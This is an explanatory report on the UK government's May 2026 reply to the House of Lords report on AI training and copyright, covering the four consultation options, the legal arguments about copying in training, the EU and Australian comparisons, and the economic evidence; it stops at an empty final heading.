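# The UK government's response to the Lords report on AI and copyright (May 2026)

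## How the report and the response came about

On 15 May 2026 the UK government responded to *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had published on 6 March (below, "the Lords report"). The report is about whether companies may train artificial intelligence on books, music, pictures and journalism without the owners' permission. The Committee has thirteen members, is chaired by Baroness Keeley, and covers the media, digital and creative industries for the Lords. It wanted permission and payment to be the starting point for commercial AI training. In 14 of the report's 38 numbered conclusions and recommendations, the Committee asked the government to act.

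In its answer ("the response"), the government shared many of the Committee's worries but did not commit to any change in the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the government repeated that it had no preferred reform, but it did not rule out the one the Committee most wanted it to reject, an exception to copyright that would let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. It agreed that developers need a licence unless an existing exception covers them. It would not, for now, intervene in the licensing market or make developers disclose their training data. It promised a consultation, a taskforce, a review and a working group.

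### What copyright covers, and where training makes copies

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 sets out UK copyright law. Protection begins automatically once someone has made a qualifying work, such as a novel, news article, photograph, song, piece of software, film, sound recording or broadcast. Anyone other than the rightsholder (the person or company that owns the copyright) generally needs permission, usually through a licence, to copy the work, distribute it, perform it, adapt it or put it online. One item can carry several rights. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ("the March report"), which ministers published between the Lords report and the response, gives the example of a recorded pop song, which may involve a composer, a lyricist, the producer of the recording and the performers on it.

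Copyright protects only the expression in a work, so a reporter's rival can report the same facts in other words, and a painter can work in another painter's style. A person infringes copyright only if they copy the whole or a substantial part of a work without permission and no exception applies. Copyright is also territorial, so the law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying happens.

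Developers build generative AI models, which produce text, images, music or code on request, from collections of such works that often contain billions of items. Copying starts when a developer collects the works, long before there is a model. The developer either uses crawlers, programs that visit web pages one after another, to scrape content into a database, or downloads a collection that somebody else has scraped, such as Common Crawl. The developer then pre-processes the data by removing duplicates, splitting text into tokens (words or parts of words that the software handles as numbers) and compressing images. This may make further copies, many of them temporary.

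Under the Act, a copy can be in any medium, but if a work is compressed enough, it becomes debatable whether the result is still a copy. The government illustrated this in the March report with a drawing of a cartoon mouse. Cartoon mice generally have ears and a tail, but the particular shape the artist gave them is creative expression, and a compressed file that keeps that expression is still a copy.

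During training, software repeatedly runs the material through the model and has it predict, for example, a missing word or the noise added to a picture. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The finished model consists of these weights and does not store works the way a database does, but it can memorise a work, particularly one that recurs in the training data, and reproduce it later. Copying can also happen when the model is in use. Many chatbots and search tools fetch outside material to answer a question (retrieval-augmented generation), and an answer may itself repeat a substantial part of someone's work.

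The British argument is mostly about collecting copyright works and training AI models on them. When the Committee reported, no UK court had decided whether training on such works without a licence infringes copyright. The picture library Getty Images had sued the developer Stability AI, but it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

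Parliament has made two relevant exceptions to copyright. Section 29A of the Act, which dates from 2014, allows copying for *text and data mining* (TDM), the automated analysis of material for patterns and trends, but only for non-commercial research. The researcher must already have lawful access to the material and must acknowledge the source where practicable. A university team mining journals it subscribes to, purely for research, can use this exception, but a company building a product for sale cannot. Section 28A allows temporary copies that are essential to a technical process and have no independent economic significance, such as those a web browser keeps. The UK has no general exception for commercial mining. The EU has one, but it does not apply if a rightsholder has reserved the rights. Japan and Singapore have broader exceptions, and developers in the United States rely on *fair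 use*, a defence that courts weigh case by case.

### The four options of December 2024

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which held office from 2024 to 2026, opened its consultation, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on 17 December 2024. The consultation set out four options, numbered 0 to 3. A hypothetical start-up in Bristol illustrates how they differ. It wants to build and sell an image generator, which it will train in the UK, and it would like to use 3,000 pictures that a photographer displays publicly on her website.

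| Option | What the law would be | What happens to the 3,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | Copying for commercial training needs a licence unless an existing exception applies | The start-up must get a licence from the photographer. If it copies without asking, she has a claim, but no rule obliges it to tell her what it used |
| 1. Strengthen copyright | Licences in all cases, with disclosure by developers and possibly narrower exceptions and rules for models trained abroad | The start-up still needs her licence, and she has a better chance of finding out if it went ahead without one |
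| 2. Broad exception | Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for data mining, for any purpose | The start-up may copy the pictures without asking or paying. She can only put them behind a paywall or try to block its crawler |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | As option 2, except where the rightsholder has reserved the rights in a form that machines can read; developers must also be more open about their sources | The start-up may copy the pictures unless she has put such a reservation in place. If she has, it needs a licence |

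Option 3 is harder to apply than it looks in the table. The photographer might mark her own site, for example, while a magazine that once bought a picture shows it on an unmarked page. Many rightsholders told the consultation that a reservation should apply to the work wherever it appears. Many developers wanted to follow only the signals present where their crawlers collect material, and OpenAI objected that otherwise every training run would need a new legal review of the data.

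The effect of option 3 also depends on how many people opt out, and the government conceded in the March report that it could not forecast this. If most owners of valuable work reserve their rights, the start-up has to buy licences much as it would under option 0. If few do, because the tools are awkward or copies of their work are on too many platforms, the result is close to option 2. Ministers had therefore consulted on a preferred policy that could have had nearly the same effect as either of two options they had rejected.

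Under all four options, the photographer could still sue if the generator produced an image that reproduced a substantial part of one of hers, because the exceptions in options 2 and 3 cover only copying for analysis. If it produced new images in her style, copyright would not usually help her under any of the options.

### From the 2022 proposal to the 2025 Act

This was the second time a British government had proposed an exception for commercial TDM. The Intellectual Property Office, the government body for copyright and patents, consulted on AI in 2021 and in June 2022 proposed an exception that would have allowed TDM for any purpose. The Conservative government later said it would not pursue a "broad copyright exception" and instead planned a voluntary code of practice, which a working group was to draft by the summer of 2023. The group could not agree on a code, and none was adopted.

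The Committee had been pressing for a decision through much of this period. In May 2024 its then chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to the Secretary of State about the government's response to an earlier report on large language models. She called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

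Labour's ministers initially preferred option 3, the exception with an opt-out. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI copyright regime steers away from requiring licences in all cases*, they argued in the consultation paper that requiring a licence in every case would probably harm the UK's competitiveness in AI. The government called greater transparency from developers "a prerequisite", and a minister told the Lords in January 2025 that the plan would go ahead only if opting out were simple, effective and accessible for rightsholders of all sizes (the debate is in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025)). The consultation had drawn more than 11,500 responses when it closed on 25 February 2025, and only about 3% of respondents backed option 3.

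The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament in the same months. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, proposed amendments that would have reinforced the application of existing copyright law to AI models and required developers to be more open about the copyright works they trained on. Members across the House of Lords supported her, and more than 400 signatories from the creative industries wrote to the Prime Minister in favour. AI founders, investors and some academics called the amendments "a serious threat" to Britain's potential to lead in AI in a rival open letter. Sir Chris Bryant, who was minister for both the creative industries and data protection, told the Commons that he accepted the intention behind the amendments but did not think they belonged in a data bill.

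Parliament did not adopt the amendments. By way of compromise, as Pinsent Masons put it, the government accepted a statutory timetable. Three sections of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contain it:

- Section 135 required an assessment, by 19 March 2026, of the economic impact of each of the four options, including the impact on copyright owners, developers and users.
- Section 136 required a report by the same date on the use of copyright works in AI development. It had to cover technical tools, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement.
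- Section 137 required a progress update, which the government published on 15 December 2025.

All three duties require ministers to publish something, but none requires them to choose an option, so they could meet the deadline without settling the main question.

### Two reports in twelve days

The Committee opened its inquiry on 3 November 2025, aiming to feed into the government's work. It had examined AI and copyright several times since 2022 and deliberately kept this inquiry short. It took written evidence until 3 December, receiving 29 submissions, and heard 21 witnesses over seven oral sessions. The witnesses included the heads of the Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers and UK Music, representatives of Google, techUK and the Startup Coalition, and academic copyright lawyers. This evidence is enough to learn what the organised interests want and why, but hardly enough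 to measure how common any view is. The Committee said it had not expected to find straightforward solutions in the time.

Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for science and technology, and Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for culture, also gave evidence. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Keeley asked them whether they would follow Australia, which had ruled out a broad text and data mining exception in October 2025. Kendall described a "reset moment", and Nandy said that ministers would take time to work through the problem with technical working groups. Both implied that no final position would come in March.

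The Lords report was ordered to be printed on 24 February, so the Committee had finished its text before it could see what the government would publish under the Act. It recommended that ministers use the government's forthcoming report to set out the steps and timetable towards a final decision. The government published that report and the economic assessment on 18 March, twelve days after the Lords report came out and one day before the statutory deadline. The opt-out exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and ministers named no new preferred option. They proposed to gather more evidence, monitor the courts and the licensing market, and consider alternatives such as a narrower exception for research. They also undertook to consider the Committee's findings carefully.

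In a written statement the same day, the UK government cited the Lords report as recognising that "it will take time to get this right". This is a selective reading. The Committee did say that ministers were right to seek evidence before deciding, but it also said that prolonged uncertainty had undermined trust and stalled licensing and investment, and it asked for a final decision within 12 months.

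The March report did propose one change to the Act, concerning the output of AI systems. Since 1988 the UK has given copyright to *computer-generated works*, which are works generated by a computer without a human author. Most countries have no such rule. US law requires a human author, and EU law in effect does too. Hong Kong and Singapore have provisions like the British one, and some Chinese courts have protected AI-generated images. The British rule also fits poorly with the requirement that a work be original, because courts test originality by looking for an author's own creative choices.

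The government found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses this protection. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it, and OpenAI said that removal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in its models' outputs. However, of the 34% of respondents who answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation, 41% expected a negative effect. The most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and reform might be better. The government proposed to keep monitoring the protection and to remove it unless evidence of its value emerged.

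Copyright would continue to cover works that a person creates with AI assistance, and wholly generated music and video could still qualify as sound recordings and films. Wholly generated text and still images would lose protection. If a customer of the Bristol start-up typed a short prompt and made no creative choices, the resulting picture would probably have no copyright.

### The response of 15 May

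A government response is a written reply to a select committee's report, and this one dealt with each recommendation. The government has undertaken to answer most committee reports within two months, according to Parliament's entry for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). The Committee lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the answering department. The department took ten weeks, nine days longer than the two-month period.

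The government has undertaken only to reply. Ministers need not accept any recommendation, and their promises in a response do not legally bind them or their successors. A committee that dislikes the answer can write to ministers, as Stowell did in 2024, or question them again in public. In Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Keeley welcomed the confirmation that ministers no longer preferred the opt-out exception, repeated that only mandatory disclosure would be enough, and promised "a continued dialogue with Ministers".

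Lawyers who read the response found that much of it restated the March report. Such documents are "rarely revelatory", according to Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, which also lists the four strands of work that the government said would begin in the coming months:

- a consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a real person's voice or likeness, in the summer of 2026;
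- a taskforce on labels for AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a review of the means by which creators can control their works online, including best practice on disclosure of training data;
- a working group on whether the government should help independent and smaller creative organisations to license their work.

It is a little unclear how much of this was new on 15 May. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) traces all four strands to the government's announcements of 18 March, but Slaughter and May treat the summer date for the digital replicas consultation as an addition. None of the four strands is a bill. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026) points out that the recent King's Speech, which set out the government's legislative plans for the coming session, included no AI legislation.

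## Whether AI developers may train without a licence

Three of the 14 requests from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concern whether AI developers may train without a licence. The Committee asked ministers to rule out any reform that would remove the incentive to license works for AI training (paragraph 39), to state publicly that commercial developers operating in the UK should obtain licences (paragraph 71), and to rule out a new copyright exception with an opt-out (paragraph 177). Ministers partly met the request for a public statement on licensing but did not make either of the other two commitments.

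The requests rest on a legal argument in paragraphs 36 to 38. Developers copy works to train models, and copying the whole or a substantial part of a work is reproduction, which needs permission unless an exception applies. This is true even if the finished model does not contain the work, and even if the process is called "learning". Technology companies would not be asking for a new exception if they thought the existing ones clearly covered commercial training. The Committee accepted that the courts must interpret the law, and said only that training "may" count as reproduction. Getty's appeal against Stability AI, which reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, will not answer every open question, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

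### Copies made in training

It is hard to dispute that developers make copies. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright academic at Brunel, told the Committee that the law covers copies in any form, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex said that building a training dataset will "in almost every case" involve copying a work at some point. The UK government agrees, saying in the March report that anyone who downloads a dataset of creative works in the UK makes copies and infringes copyright unless they have a licence or an exception applies.

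It is less clear whether the later stages involve copying. Guadamuz has pointed out that works are no longer recognisable once a developer has cleaned them and mixed them with other data, and heavily compressed versions may no longer count as copies. But if a developer infringed copyright by downloading a novel, compressing it afterwards does not undo the infringement. Whether compressed versions count as copies would matter more to a developer that received the material already compressed, for example from a supplier abroad.

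The technology companies mostly argued that copyright should not control the copying involved in training. Google told the Committee that models need the "total collection of works" and not any particular one. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, said a single item contributes "in effect, zero". He thought developers should need licences only for distinctive datasets or when copyright material appears in a model's output.

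The argument that each work adds almost nothing to a model is about price. If a model is trained on a billion works, a fair fee for each might be less than the cost of finding its owner, which is a serious reason to consider collective licensing or an exception. But the test for infringement is whether someone copied a substantial part of a work, whether or not they needed it. And if the collection as a whole is essential, as Google says, the works in it cannot all contribute nothing.

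Meta said that training extracts "non-expressive data and grammatical patterns" from works. This is a better argument, because copyright does not protect facts or grammar. However, a developer has to copy the protected text to extract the unprotected patterns, and countries write data mining exceptions to allow such copying. So Meta has a good case for creating an exception, but has not shown that developers do not need one.

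Roxanne Carter of Google argued that developers should not need licences to train on openly accessible web pages, since the resulting systems produce "wholly new content". This argument could help a developer in the United States, where courts deciding on fair use ask whether the use is "transformative", but UK law has no fair use principle. The Committee replied that Google's Gemini and AI Overviews retrieve and summarise particular sources. That is true when people use the products, but it does not rebut her point about training.

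### The comparison with human learning

Some technology witnesses told the Committee that a model trained on public material learns patterns from it, much as a person would. Guadamuz, who does not accept the analogy, explained that it is appealing because nobody thinks a novelist infringes copyright by having read other novels, so it seems that a machine wouldn't either. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, made a narrower argument to the government's consultation, saying that the right to analyse lawfully acquired information should be the same for human and machine readers.

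The Committee relied partly on the US Copyright Office, which has said the analogy between AI training and human learning "rests on a faulty premise". People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas developers make perfect copies, analyse them almost instantly and build models that can produce competing works at "superhuman speed and scale". Guadamuz also stressed the industrial scale of training. Bosher called words such as "reading" and "learning" "misleading metaphorical rhetoric" and wanted policymakers to avoid them.

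Scale is a good reason for Parliament to treat machines differently from people, but even a single unlicensed copy can infringe. A novelist can read a borrowed book without copying it, but would need permission or an exception to photocopy a whole library for study at home. Even reading on a screen involves copyright, because the web browser makes temporary copies that need an exception (section 28A).

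On this view, it does not matter much whether models "really" learn. In its March report, the UK government uses the word "learn" freely and still concludes that developers need a licence or an exception for the copies they download.

### What the campaign for an exception suggests

The Committee's inference from the industry's lobbying holds for the existing exceptions. Google and Microsoft told the Committee that the exception for non-commercial research does not suit modern AI development, because universities and companies work together and often hope to sell the result. Some developers have cited the exception for temporary copies, but Bosher did not think large-scale training met its conditions. A dataset that a company keeps and reuses is hard to describe as transient.

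In paragraph 37 the Committee described support for a broad exception as an attempt to lower the risk of litigation by weakening copyright, rather than a neutral effort to clarify the law. A broad exception would weaken copyright, but developers' support for one is poor evidence of what they believe about their legal position. A company that expected to win in court might still want an exception, because losing can be expensive. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in a US case over pirated books.

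Rightsholders also ask the government to clarify rules they think favour them. Creative industry witnesses told the Committee that UK law was "absolutely clear", but the Alliance for IP, which represents rightsholders, asked the government for a formal notice confirming that the temporary copies exception does not replace licensing.

Overall, the Committee has the stronger argument about copying in the UK. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on a specialist intellectual property blog, treats copyright's relevance to training as beyond doubt and the current dispute as one between licensing and exceptions.

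The technology trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with the Committee's recommendations the day after the Lords report came out, but said it still wanted to work with the government and the creative industries. It asked for more clarity on how to encourage text and data mining, so that Britain could attract investment in developing, deploying and fine-tuning AI.

UK copyright law may matter most for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised collection. Large developers told the UK government that they train their large general-purpose models abroad, usually in the United States. British start-ups often adapt these models in the UK and have less money to move the work elsewhere. The Startup Coalition backed option 2, the broad exception without an opt-out, and argued that the alternatives would entrench the advantage of the "tech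 giants".

The Committee's emphasis on large developers is incomplete, because a licensing rule can burden a small British company more than Google. But a broad copyright exception might not help that company much, because it would cover only works the company could lawfully access, and specialised collections are often not on the open web.

### The government's statement on licences

The response contains a sentence close to the one the Committee asked for. According to Slaughter and May, the government wrote that developers "must seek permission and acquire licences" to use copyright works "unless they can show an existing copyright exception applies". This is firmer than the December 2024 consultation, which stressed "legal uncertainty" for developers, and it puts the burden of identifying an exception on the developer. The Bristol start-up would struggle to find one for the photographer's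 3,000 pictures.

The government's sentence still falls short of paragraph 71. The Committee wanted a public statement of what ministers expect from commercial developers "operating in the UK", with a licensing-first approach as the baseline for the British market. The government instead described the present law in a reply to a select committee. That law does not generally reach copying done abroad, so a developer could train in California, sell its product in Britain and say that the sentence did not apply to its training. The sentence also gives no assurance about the future, since Parliament could create a broad exception next year that developers could rely on.

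### "No longer preferred" and "ruled out"

Commentators have disagreed about what the government closed off in March. An article in the Law Society Gazette described ministers as "abandoning" the proposal for an exception with an opt-out. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported that they had "formally ruled out" a broad exception without an opt-out, while dropping the opt-out version only as their preference. The law firm's note Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026) pointed out that ministers had not definitively ruled out the opt-out version, despite the Committee's request. The wording of the March report settles most of this:

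| Type of exception | What the government wrote in March 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any purpose, no opt-out (option 2) | "we propose not to take forward this option at this time" | Set aside for now |
| Any purpose, with opt-out (option 3) | "no longer the government's preferred way forward" | Not preferred, but still possible |
| Any purpose, with compulsory payment | "We will gather further evidence on alternative approaches" | Possible, though ministers expect difficulty in agreeing a fair rate |
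| Research or public interest only | The same promise to gather evidence | Under consideration, with no settled scope |

Lewis Silkin is therefore right about option 3, and Computer Weekly overstated what happened to option 2. The words "at this time" leave room for the government to return to it, and one of the government's reasons, the "still uncertain international picture", could change. The government used firmer language about option 2, which it had never favoured, than about the policy it had just dropped.

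The response changed none of this. Slaughter and May quote it as saying that the government would not reform copyright "unless or until it is confident" that reform would meet its objectives. Berry Smith summarised the position as no current plans to amend the law. In October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, still described the opt-out as no longer preferred. She told the minister in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended.

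The distinction matters because it affects whether companies buy licences now. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the Committee that many image-generation companies her organisation approached had preferred to wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. A developer with even a modest chance of getting the same pictures free next year has a reason to delay paying. Describing the option as "no longer preferred" probably reduces that chance but does not remove it.

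More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in the United States by March, most of them about fair use, and the UK government argued that their outcomes would affect how any British exception worked. That is a reason not to adopt an exception yet, but a weaker reason for refusing to rule out option 3, which had few committed supporters. In the consultation, 81% of respondents chose stronger copyright and 10% the status quo, though many had used template answers circulated by campaigns. Several developers of foundation models also opposed option 3, because they expected so many copyright owners to opt out that the exception would achieve little. OpenAI and Anthropic argued for a broader exception. techUK said some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" for Britain to compete.

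On 15 May, Baroness Keeley objected to the opt-out approach on mainly practical grounds. She said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that it "would have been unworkable" and would have placed an unfair burden on individual rightsholders. She spoke as if the proposal had been dropped, but ministers had withdrawn only their preference for it. Better tools could in principle resolve at least part of her objection, but not that of UK Music, which told the consultation that consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

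The British Copyright Council also argued that options 2 and 3 failed every part of the "three-step test" set by several treaties. Under this test, a copyright exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The EU belongs to treaties of this kind and adopted an exception with an opt-out anyway, so the test does not obviously rule out such an exception, but a court or trade panel could still find a British version too broad.

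### Exceptions for research and the public interest

Respondents who suggested an alternative most often proposed an exception for particular uses. The UK government outlined two versions in the March report. The first would cover science and research, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), a Council of Europe body, describes it as extending the present exception for non-commercial research to commercial research. A drug company might then adapt a model using a collection of scientific papers, or use an AI tool to find and analyse papers, without separate permission for the copying. The second would cover public interest uses such as detecting harmful material online, where a tool has to analyse the material to recognise it.

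Either version would apply only to works the user had lawfully accessed, so a company could not rely on pirated copies and publishers could still charge for subscriptions. The government said it could also bar anyone from using the research exception to copy songs for a model that makes competing music. An exception limited in this way would not cover training general-purpose models, and it probably would not cover services that summarise the news.

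The government expected less damage to licensing income than under the broader exceptions, but it called its description illustrative and said it needed more evidence before it could properly assess the effects. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London proposed helping "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" and not "look-alike essays". That boundary would be hard to draw, because a company could adapt a model to answer scientific questions and later sell a version that writes textbooks.

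The Committee also considered a proposal from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. CREATe wanted the existing research exception to cover all research and development until a product reaches the market, when duties to license and disclose would begin. The exception would then depend on the stage of development, whereas in the government's sketches it depends on the purpose of the work.

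The News Media Association objected that this would let companies train on journalism without consent "at the very stage when rightsholders' leverage matters most". It also thought "market entry" was too vague to monitor. The association said that if current law discourages partnerships between universities and companies from using research collections commercially, that is "a feature, not a bug", because it stops companies from using those collections to train without a licence.

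The argument about leverage depends on enforcement. Suppose the Bristol start-up trained its generator under CREATe's exception and then needed the photographer's licence to launch. If she knew about the training and could block the launch, she might be in a stronger position than before, because the company would already have spent its money and could not easily remove her pictures from the model. But she would have no leverage if she did not know, and developers do not have to tell her what they used. The association's worry is therefore realistic, though a strong disclosure rule might make it less so.

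The Committee said it was not persuaded that the extension was "either necessary or desirable". It did not specifically reject a research exception limited by purpose, and one that did not interfere with the licensing market might be compatible with paragraph 39. But in paragraph 59 the Committee concluded that nobody had made the case for new exceptions for AI training, so it would probably oppose this one too.

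A broad exception with compulsory payment would fit paragraph 39 less well. India has proposed such an exception, which would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for royalties. Creators would receive money, but developers would no longer have to negotiate for permission.

### The EU's exception and its review

EU law has two mining exceptions, both in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4 covers mining for any purpose, including commercial training, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the rights. Option 3 resembled Article 4, and the UK government counted alignment with the EU as one of the option's advantages.

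Courts in Hamburg tested the opt-out exception in *Kneschke v LAION*. LAION publishes datasets that pair captions with links to images. The courts found that the exception would cover copies made while analysing images and assembling such a dataset for AI training, if the works were lawfully accessible and the owner had not reserved the rights. This helps developers in the EU, but only with copies made for mining. IPKat stresses that no mining exception covers the whole of AI development. In a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by a model can themselves be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when the Committee reported.

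The EU rule is also less settled than it looked when Britain proposed to follow it. A national court has referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In May, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that the European Commission had recently asked for evidence for a review of the 2019 directive and was consulting separately on technical methods for opting out.

Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise that lets AI companies work without a licence for every item while leaving owners some control. The paper, *The Battle for Data*, is a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank and received funding from Meta. Biga concedes that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners, and that the system works only if owners reserve their rights in a standard, machine-readable form. Rightsholders are much harsher. In a joint letter to the Australian prime minister, the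 News/Media Alliance (2026) and other industry groups said that experience in the EU shows that opt-outs "don't work in practice".

### Australia after it ruled out an exception

Several creative industry witnesses had pointed to Australia as the example to follow. When its government ruled out a broad text and data mining exception in October 2025, it said this would give creators certainty. It asked an expert group to consider paid collective licensing and a possible small claims forum for copyright disputes. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a British campaign group, told the Committee that ruling out an exception made the conversation far more productive.

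The certainty lasted less than a year. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, repeated the commitment to creators on 15 July 2026, and AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reports his view that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control". But two days later, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as unresolved. In September, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government was considering whether to allow training on local content. Leaked slides showed officials testing opt-outs, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

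The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, described a further idea from press reports. Developers would get legal protection for using copyright works if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals with rightsholders. The alliance called this a broad mining exception "in all but name", though it was writing about leaked proposals, not an adopted policy. British groups also took the reports seriously. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter urging Australia not to introduce an opt-out, according to the group's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

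Even if ministers had granted the request in paragraph 177, rightsholders would have had a political promise that the same government or a later one could reconsider. The promise might still have persuaded some developers to stop waiting and buy licences.

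## The economic evidence and the timing of a decision

Besides asking the government to rule out a copyright exception, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked it, in paragraph 70, to publish a final, evidence-based decision on AI and copyright within 12 months, by March 2027. The decision should treat strong copyright and fair licensing as the default, and put the long-term health of Britain's creative industries and domestic AI sector ahead of the interests of large multinational technology firms. The Committee wanted the government's March 2026 report to set out the steps and timetable for reaching that decision and list any further evidence ministers needed.

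Ministers described further research but gave no date for a decision. They said they would not reform the law "unless or until" they were confident of the benefits, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. That is a condition for changing the law, but the Committee had asked for a decision by a deadline, and ministers could have met it by firmly deciding to leave the law alone. They also did not say how much evidence they would need, so nobody outside government can judge how close they are to being confident.

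### Who answered the consultation

The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. The results it published in December 2025 covered only the online respondents, of whom 88% chose option 1 (stronger copyright), 7% option 0 (no change), 3% option 3 (an exception with an opt-out) and 0.5% option 2 (a broad exception), while 1.5% gave no preference. For the March report, officials also counted the preferences they could find in the emails, which lowered option 1 to 81% and raised option 0 to 10%.

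The emails must have been quite different from the survey answers. If the later percentages are shares of all 11,520 responses, about 430 emails favoured option 1 and about 440 favoured option 0. But the two groups may not disagree much, because many supporters of option 1 were content with copyright law itself and wanted help enforcing it.

More than 3,000 responses followed campaign templates. About 80 officials read and analysed the responses without using AI. People who send a template may sincerely hold the view it expresses, but further copies add no new argument or evidence.

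People chose whether to respond, so these percentages do not estimate public opinion, or even opinion among creators. The government acknowledged in December that the result partly reflected the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3. A consultation like this is more useful for finding arguments and objections that ministers had missed, such as the proposals for a narrower research exception, than for measuring support.

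The economic evidence is weakest on businesses that use AI without developing it. The government cautioned in March that the AI users who replied to the copyright consultation might not represent all the sectors that use AI. An accountancy firm, for example, has little reason to answer a long consultation on copyright, even if the outcome affects which AI tools it can buy. Yet the government expects most of AI's economic benefit to come from firms like this adopting it.

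### How the government assessed the four options

The UK government published its impact assessment alongside the March report. Officials described the likely effects of each option in words, without putting a monetary value on the costs or benefits or choosing a preferred option. They compared each option with two possible futures in which the law stays as it is. In one, developers continue to train models in more permissive countries and rarely pay for works that are freely available online. In the other, court rulings, new foreign laws or better blocking tools lead developers to buy more licences.

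| Option | Copyright owners | AI developers | People and businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | Licensing grows, but smaller owners still struggle to enforce their rights | Training of competitive general-purpose models stays abroad; fine-tuning in the UK may suffer too | Copyright may put off a small share of firms |
| 1. Strengthen copyright | Licensing income may rise, unless developers leave the British market | High compliance costs, which small firms would find hardest to bear | More trust in the models on sale, but perhaps fewer models and higher prices |
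| 2. Broad exception | Less licensing income and less incentive to invest in new work | The most helpful option, though energy costs and other barriers remain | Perhaps cheaper tools and more British ones, but the effect is very uncertain |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Income could rise or fall; owners must pay to set up and monitor their opt-outs | Better than today but less attractive than option 2; developers must keep track of opt-outs | Perhaps less legal risk, depending on how many owners opt out |

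The effect of each option depends heavily on how American courts rule. If they let developers train without licences, a broad British exception (option 2) would change little for the largest companies, which can already train in the United States. If they require licences, Britain would become one of the few places where developers could train for free. More developers might then come, and British copyright owners would lose more income. The exception's benefits to the AI sector and its harm to the creative industries would therefore probably grow together.

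Officials also cited a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang of how copyright affects the creation of new work. In the model, looser copyright can improve AI without discouraging creators when plenty of material already exists. When material is scarce, looser copyright discourages people from making more, which eventually holds back AI as well. A developer of a general chatbot might be in the first situation and a developer that needs current news in the second.

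The large sums in the assessment are in gross value added (GVA), the value of what a sector produces minus the cost of the goods and services it uses up. The AI sector's GVA was £11.8 billion in 2024. Officials assumed it would grow by 10% to 40% a year, roughly the pace of earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones, and reach between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. According to an OECD estimate, adopting AI across the economy could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, which officials converted into £55 billion to £140 billion of GVA in 2030.

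Both ranges are forecasts for AI in general. Officials did not estimate how much each option would add to or subtract from either sum, so the ranges are no help in choosing between the options. Given their size, though, even a small effect on adoption could matter. A change in the law that raised the gains from adoption by 2% would be worth between £1.1 billion and £2.8 billion in 2030.

There is little evidence about whether it would. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, about 1% of businesses said copyright risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. That suggests a small effect, but a firm that buys ready-made software might not notice if copyright had limited what developers could offer.

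Officials admitted other large gaps in the evidence. They did not know how far copyright holds back fine-tuning, which they regard as a British strength, and the terms of most licensing deals are secret. They also left out alternatives such as a research exception.

The government has commissioned research on how creative businesses license work to AI companies and use AI themselves. It will also collect evidence from AI firms on how copyright affects them, but it gave no completion dates for either. If ministers proposed a bill, they would have to publish a fuller assessment with it.

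### Comparing two sectors by size

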